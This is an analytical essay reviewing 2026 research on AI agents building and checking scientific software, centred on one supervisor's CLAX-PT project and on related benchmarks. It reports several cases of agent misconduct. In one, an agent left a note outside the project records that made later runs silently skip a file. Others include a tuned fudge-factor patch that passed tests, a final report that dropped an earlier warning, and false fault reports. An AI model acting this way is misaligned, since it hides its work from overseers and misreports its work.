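*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports experiments that removed the evidence for the official answer from biological datasets. The Claude agents noticed that it was missing but still received 77 percent of the benchmark's credit. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on flawed life-science analyses and found a milder version of this gap between noticing a problem and accounting for it. In 425 evaluations the agent got full marks for recognising the problem, but in 126 of these it got only half marks for reflecting it in its conclusions.

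Agents can also report problems that do not exist. Huang and colleagues included eight sound datasets as controls, of which Astra accepted only one and Claude Opus 5 accepted five. Eight datasets is a small sample, but the result suggests that Astra's good judgement about heated plates may not carry over to other fields.

Earlier agents seem to have had more basic difficulties. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026) reports that agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of records and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26 percent. The leaders' results on the heating tasks look much better, although the two studies measured different things.

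### What the heating test leaves out

SciResearch-Eval covers one kind of measurement and four kinds of missing physics, a narrow scope that Weston and colleagues chose so that they could trace each failure to a known cause. But the four effects are well-known pitfalls of thermal measurement, and a model could have read about all of them in training. An agent that can work around them may still fail to recognise a structural fault that textbooks don't describe.

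In 46 of the 93 tasks, the prompt also included a hint that the simulator might be wrong, because it asked for ranges that reflected "any inadequacy of the supplied model". The agent in CLAX-PT was given no such hint at the start. The wording may not have mattered much. Opus's coverage was 58 percent on missing-physics tasks without it and 66 percent on the closest equivalent with it, and Astra's was 84 and 97 percent. But Sonnet 5.5 did slightly worse with the wording, and the two sets of tasks differed in other ways.

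Weston and colleagues released a version of the test that people can play, but they collected no results from people, so there is no human baseline. Nobody knows whether a specialist in thermal measurement would beat Opus's 62 percent or match Fable's 99 percent. A fair comparison would need some care, because people see the data as graphs while agents see summaries.

Each agent could run up to four extra experiments. Astra always used all four on the missing-physics tasks, while Opus used about two on average. A larger allowance might widen the gap, since Astra would probably use it, but the researchers did not test this.

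The test's largest omission for research software is a program that the agent can redesign. The agent can run and fit the simulator but cannot add a joint or a varying conductivity to it. The test therefore measures whether an agent can get a reliable answer despite a structural fault, whereas the CLAX-PT agent had to replace the structure.

*Unsatz* (2026) tests that other skill. Its agents experiment on 80 artificial systems and have to build a model's structure as well as find its coefficients. The strongest of nine language models solved 48. Some agents worked out a system's hidden states, or which parts influence one another, but then wrote inadequate equations for them. They also accepted changes because these reduced the error on the fitting data. The paper recommends testing a model where it could fail instead of where it was fitted, which is much the same habit that led Astra to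 turn down the heater.

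## Is architectural judgement a lasting human role?

In May 2026, six months before the heating tests, Nguyen called architectural and physical judgement the "irreducible" human role in scientific software. The argument rests on CLAX-PT and has six steps:

1. The agent spent 33 sessions in a structure that could not represent the physics, and did not leave it.
2. A general request to reconsider made no difference, but naming a physical concept led to a redesign.
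3. The agent also committed the number 0.27 without asking what it meant, although it could answer that question once someone asked.
4. It therefore lacked explanatory agency, the capacity to ask, unprompted, whether a solution works for the right reason.
5. Greater scale alone does not obviously give a model this capacity.
6. The judgement therefore stays with people.

The word "irreducible" overstates the conclusion. Nguyen also writes that authorship should stay with the supervisor "until agents develop this capacity" and leaves open whether more capable agents would ask the question themselves.

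The argument is strongest if we accept that the agent knew enough. The agent had already mapped the right branch of the reference code, carried out the redesign in one session, and answered correctly about 0.27. More reading or better coding would not obviously have helped, because it lacked a reason to doubt its own approach.

The way models are trained adds some support, though Nguyen does not make this argument. Suppose one program uses the right formula, another uses a tuned number, and both pass the same tests. Rewarding a model for passing those tests rewards both programs equally, so more training of this kind will not teach it to prefer the right formula. But this holds only while both programs pass, and hidden tests at other parameter values would favour the right formula. Models might therefore be slow to develop architectural judgement, but this argument does not rule it out.

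### What one project can establish

Nguyen describes the failed request as generic, but it already included the diagnostic question: "please reconsider whether your existing kernel-matrix structure can represent the target physics". The agent stood by its design, so it wrongly answered a question its supervisor had raised. With 0.27, the agent failed to raise the question but answered it correctly when asked. Nguyen treats both as a lack of explanatory agency, but they need different remedies. A routine can remind an agent to ask what each tuned number means, but an agent that wrongly believes its structure is adequate needs a better grasp of the physics or a more specific question.

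The record also shows only that the agent did not find a solution in the time it had. The paper's appendix dates the last early bug to 4 April and the redesign to 8 April, so the 33 sessions seem to have taken about four days. Many researchers have been stuck for longer. Nguyen suggests that a graduate student would have grown uncomfortable with an unexplained 0.27 and eventually asked about it. That is plausible, but no student took part in the study.

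Nguyen acknowledges several other limits. The study covers one project, one supervisor and one kind of agent. The account of who proposed what relies partly on memory, although a separate log supports Nguyen's authorship of the redesign. It shows that, the day before the redesign, Nguyen had asked another agent to run the multipole calculation in parallel over angles. Nguyen also stepped in only when the agent had been stuck for several sessions, and saw no case in which the supervisor's intuition was wrong or slower than the agent's own route. A record of interventions made only at those points would rarely contain such a case. To compare their error rates, someone would have to judge the agent's decisions and the supervisor's interventions independently.

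Nobody has tested which part of the hint mattered. Nguyen proposes giving stuck agents one of three kinds of help: a general request to reconsider, a physical concept with no pointer to the code, or a pointer to the code with no physics. If the pointer alone worked as well as the concept, a better search of the reference code might have made the supervisor's hint unnecessary.

Nguyen's division of the 15 events (ten for the agent alone, two with help, three for a physicist) also needs correcting. The appendix marks 11 events as autonomous, including a change to how a test measures error, which Nguyen's summary lists separately. In one of the remaining ten, the agent introduced the 0.27 patch alone, but this created a fault instead of resolving one. The three events that needed a physicist should be counted as two, because the rejection of the patch and the formula that replaced it share a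 row.

Excluding the test change and the introduction of the patch leaves 13 faults. The agent fixed nine alone, fixed two faster with help, and needed Nguyen for the other two. The share it handled alone rises only from 67 to 69 percent. The two faster fixes are the least certain entries, because the bugs named in the paper's text don't match those in its table, and the two rounds of classification differed on whether the agent had needed help with either. The count also doesn't reflect the effort involved. By Nguyen's account, the last three rows took far more sessions than the other twelve together.

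### Newer agents that could change the structure

The best evidence that newer models supply some of the missing judgement comes from the heating tests, where Claude Fable 5.2 usually named the missing effect and the older Sonnet 4.5 almost never did. A defender of Nguyen can reply that those agents could not edit the simulator, whereas the CLAX-PT agent had to doubt and replace a structure it had chosen itself. Cases in which an agent could change the structure are therefore more informative.

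Agents can restructure a program to make it faster. In *Is manual software optimization a thing of the past?*, Poličar, Špendl and Hočevar (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 three scientific programs, strict correctness checks and no further guidance. One task was to score how active groups of genes are in each tissue sample. Existing programs handled each pair of sample and group separately, but the agent turned the whole calculation into one multiplication of a sparse matrix (one made up mostly of zeros). Scoring 2,000 groups in 1,000 samples took 2.2 seconds instead of five minutes. Another task was to count small patterns of connection in a network. The agent devised a new algorithm that analysed a network of human proteins in 13 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for Orca, a widely used program whose counts it had to match exactly.

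HI.SIM also needed little human input, but its agent mostly removed wasted work, whereas the agent used by Poličar and colleagues invented a new method. However, they had asked for better scaling, which gave the agent a reason to look for a new structure. It could also time each idea to check at once whether it was an improvement. Nobody had asked the CLAX-PT agent for a new structure until late in the project, and small changes to the coefficients kept improving some of its numbers.

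Quantum optics provides a closer counterexample to the 0.27 episode. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to analyse light from colour centres, which are light-emitting defects in a crystal. The agent had 110 measurements of how quickly the light from a diamond device faded, and had to work out what was emitting it. It drew up five models that differed mainly in the number of emitters. Models with three or four emitters scored better than the model with two, even on a measure that penalises complexity. But the higher-scoring models required light to fade faster than the detector could register, so the agent rejected them and settled on two emitters, the number the researchers had suspected.

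The agent therefore rejected a better score for a physical reason, without being prompted at that moment. But the workflow required it to propose rival models and check that each was physically motivated, and the researchers had supplied a document listing physical constraints. The CLAX-PT agent had a rule against tuned numbers, but no instruction to propose alternatives.

Kleidermacher and colleagues also measured how consistent such choices are by having the agent plan the diamond analysis 30 times and comparing the lists of candidate models. On their scale, identical lists score 1, and two lists of five models that share three score 0.6. The average was 0.64 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.61 for the stronger Claude Fable 5. When they fixed one plan and repeated only the analysis 35 times, the middle half of the results for each quantity spanned less than 1.8 percent of the typical value. The choice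 of structures to consider therefore varied far more than the fitting, which is a reason not to generalise from one agent's choice in CLAX-PT. Fable usually listed more candidate models than Sonnet, but it rarely included a physical effect that Sonnet had never proposed.

*Agentic programs as an emerging form of scientific software* (Lim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes DeMARS, a materials science program that deliberately leaves some structural decisions to an agent. DeMARS builds atomic models of crystals in which experiments reveal only the average contents of some sites. In one compound, each chromium atom sits among four atoms of oxygen or fluorine. Placing the oxygen and fluorine at random gave 18 of 48 chromium atoms either no fluorine neighbour or two. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, reasoned from the electric charges that each chromium atom should have exactly one, and made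 this a rule. The resulting structure was more stable, with an energy lower by 34 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The agent had a hint, because the data file cited a paper that named the compound's family. Still, the agent changed which structures the program could generate, and an independent calculation supported the change.

Other projects from 2026 look more like CLAX-PT. *Aether.jl* (Ho, 2026) describes 60 logged sessions in July and August spent building a program that simulates magnetised gas in space. Ho accepted the agent's work without correction in 20 sessions. Of the other 40, Ho classed 13 as mainly about software architecture and 12 as mainly about physics or numerical methods. Most of the architectural complaints Ho describes concern needlessly elaborate code, such as a task scheduler where a fixed sequence of steps would do, rather than calculations that cannot represent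 the physics.

The physics cases are more relevant. In one, the agent copied a method for slow flows from a paper but left out a pressure term, which cancelled the method's benefit. The program passed the standard shock tests, and only a line-by-line comparison with the paper exposed the fault. In another, a turbulence simulation blew up and the agent searched the crash logs for a software bug. It took a physicist to recognise that the numerical method had overshot in places and set off runaway growth of the magnetic field. However, Ho's rules told agents to stop and ask before departing from an agreed design, so we cannot tell from the log whether they would have redesigned anything by themselves.

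Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents received the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days for each and $3,000 for model use, and the original authors graded the results. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both of its papers. In each project the agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. Automated reviews identified many of the flaws that the human graders later found, and the agent responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way. The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but the pattern resembles that of the 33 sessions.

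AI models would need more than a greater willingness to change course. *PACE-Bench* (2026) tests small language models that repeatedly rewrite code to adapt to changes in simulated physics. Cautious methods got stuck on near-copies of their early designs, while radical ones often rewrote the code without getting closer to a solution.

None of these cases shows an agent deciding on its own to abandon a structure it had worked on for many sessions because the physics required another, but they don't show Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra failing to do so either. Testing these models on CLAX-PT as it stood before the stall would now give a result that is hard to interpret, because they may have read the answer in Nguyen's paper. A fair test needs a similar fault that nobody has published.

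### Raising a question and answering it

If an agent can answer a diagnostic question but does not raise it unprompted, other software can supply the question. *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems* (2026) describes such a system for experiments with optical fibres. One agent proposes an explanation, and a separate physics agent questions it until the proposal lists its assumptions, rival explanations, an experiment that would tell them apart, and the conditions for rejecting it. The questions do not have to come from a person or from the agent that made the proposal.

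Models have become very good at finding errors when asked to look for them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), a benchmark of economics papers on the effects of public policies, with errors planted in them. It measures recall, the share of planted errors that a model finds. The first reasoning models had a recall of around 30 percent. By February 2026, about eighteen months later, the best models found five in six errors, and in July OpenAI's 5.6 Sol, running in Codex, reached 99 percent on papers with a single error.

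This rapid improvement is evidence against treating any weakness in checking as permanent. But the 99 percent figure supports a narrower conclusion. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, and the models' stated confidence is too unreliable to show when a person can skip the check. The benchmark also covers only kinds of error classified in advance. A similar list of errors for physics programs could include a missing dependence on direction, but only after someone had thought of it.

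Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured with an earlier model. Suppose 2 of 100 commits contain a structural fault, and a checker catches nearly all such faults but flags 20 percent of sound commits. It will raise about 22 alarms, of which 20 are false. A supervisor who has dismissed a dozen false alarms may dismiss a real one too. This is a realistic worry, since Astra reported faults in most of the sound datasets in the biology tests.

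Omissions may be harder to find than mistakes. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes a system that keeps detailed records of AI-run research, tested whether auditing agents could spot errors in research claims. In one example, a coding agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it, which makes a model look better than it is. The agent's final report dropped an earlier warning about this, and all three auditors missed the omission.

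Asking questions also does not help if the agent answers badly or does not act on the answer. The CLAX-PT agent defended its structure when asked, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues responded to criticism by adding caveats. Compulsory questions would probably have caught the 0.27 patch on the day. Catching the redshift-space fault would have required a question specifically about direction-dependent damping, or a model able to work out that this damping mattered.

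### Supervision or model

Nguyen also claims that the supervision protocol, rather than the model's capability, was the main reason the finished program could be trusted. Testing this would require running different models under the same protocol and the same model under different protocols, and Nguyen did neither.

The project's history does not fit the claim well. Nguyen credits three practices with catching what the oracle tests missed: testing at several cosmologies, keeping a shared log, and banning fudge factors. But neither the tests nor the ban kept out the 0.27 patch, and the log did not end the stall. In both episodes, a physicist who knew the theory rescued the program. The protocol gave Nguyen chances to use that knowledge, and the ban gave a reason to question the patch, but a supervisor without that knowledge could have followed every rule and still accepted the program.

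*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) varied both the model and how the agents were organised. The task was to translate MCFM, a large particle-physics program, from Fortran to C++. Each of the 14 runs started from the same code, instructions and tests. In the loop designs, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. CodeScribe, the team's own software, enforced limits on what the agents could do, whereas with Claude Code those limits were only written in the prompt.

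| Organisation | Model | Runs | Files finished per run | Cost per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScribe loop | Opus 5 | 3 | 12 to 15 | $0.95 to $1.07 |
| CodeScribe loop | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 4 to 10 | $1.01 to $1.60 |
| CodeScribe loop | Sonnet 5 | 2 | 3 | $1.94 to $2.09 |
| Claude Code loop | Opus 5 | 2 | 13 to 15 | $1.18 to $1.88 |
| Claude Code loop | Sonnet 5 | 1 | 3 | $1.12 |
| Claude Code, many agents | Opus 5 | 1 | 15 | $2.91 |
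| Claude Code, many agents | Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | 2 | 13 to 16 | $1.98 to $2.58 |

Changing the model under CodeScribe altered the number of finished files up to fivefold. With Opus 5 throughout, changing the organisation hardly affected that number, but the most expensive organisation cost roughly three times as much as the cheapest. The comparison may understate what organisation can do, because agents could not start new work while three batches of about five files awaited human approval. This probably capped the best runs at around 15 files. All the runs also used the same tests and written specification, the parts of a protocol that Nguyen relied on most.

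Translating one file in MCFM required judgement beyond what the tests and specification provided. The file defines four levels of numerical precision in a way that has no direct equivalent in C++. Some runs translated them into numeric types that later code could use, while others wrote plain integers, which later code could not use in the same way. Both versions passed every test because the translated code never referred to the definitions. One run under Claude Code flagged the file for a person to decide, but also saved a note outside the project's records. Because of that note, three later runs skipped the file without the researchers' knowledge. Dhruv and colleagues point out that a wrong assumption could spread in the same way.

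Research on agents' reasoning also offers some evidence that the model matters more than the scaffold, the software that runs it in a loop. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* covers more than 25,000 runs with three older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5 percent. But the study compared only two general-purpose scaffolds, and neither resembled supervision by an expert. In another experiment, agents received the opening steps of a successful run. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, this helped only when they had nearly the whole solution. In CLAX-PT, a hint that contained far less of the solution worked, perhaps because the agent already knew where the right code was.

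A protocol can have a large effect when it requires a particular kind of reasoning. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only planned its work spent 83 percent of its steps on tests and none on revising its beliefs. When a protocol made the agent track each hypothesis and the evidence for it, the agent did revise its beliefs, sometimes reversing its initial view. The advice in the heating tests had a smaller effect, changing coverage far less than the choice of model did. On this evidence, a protocol can make an agent take a step it would otherwise skip, but the model largely determines how well the agent takes it.

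### Capability and responsibility

Nguyen argues that credit should reflect how irreplaceable a contribution was, not how much work it took. This makes credit depend on which agents exist. If a later model could have found the missing damping, Nguyen's insight would count for less, although Nguyen did the same thing. The argument is even weaker as an account of responsibility. The head of a laboratory is responsible for a student's analysis even when the student did it better than the head could have, and a scientist who publishes an agent's results is in a similar position.

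*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026 by the non-profit research institute Ai2, reports on interviews with 17 people in the natural, applied and social sciences. It groups their concerns about trust under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Many interviewees were happy to hand over coding, large datasets and administrative work. Besides correct answers, the scientists wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method, which files it had opened, and who would stand behind the findings. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes on all these points, but it would not settle who is accountable. With 17 interviewees from an existing network, the study can show what kinds of concern scientists have, but not how common each one is.

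Ai2 concludes that delegating a task does not remove a scientist's responsibility for how it is done. The Idaho team's rule also holds people responsible, by treating whoever directs an agent as the author of its output. Lim and colleagues would still let people step back from routine work. In their scheme, people set the goal and the governing principles and correct the program when it fails in a new way. A mature program runs without anyone checking each result, and should either deliver a validated structure or detect that it cannot. They have refined DeMARS on more than 800 crystal files, turning recurring corrections into permanent rules. This arrangement suits a narrow task with good automatic checks, but would be much riskier for a new theory of galaxy clustering.

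Responsibility means little if the responsible person cannot judge the work. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes verifying what agents produce as a foundational role for researchers, and observes that the bottleneck is already moving from writing code to checking it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) expects agents to move far ahead of people, probably in mathematics first, and advises planning to control them instead of trying to keep up. It still recommends training more people, because auditing and steering agents requires people who understand the field.

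That understanding may become harder to acquire. Nguyen could recognise the missing damping because of years spent on the theory, and a student who leaves every derivation to an agent gets less of that practice. One of the scientists Ai2 interviewed doubted that a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing from producing it. Another, an early-career biologist, was limiting their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach.
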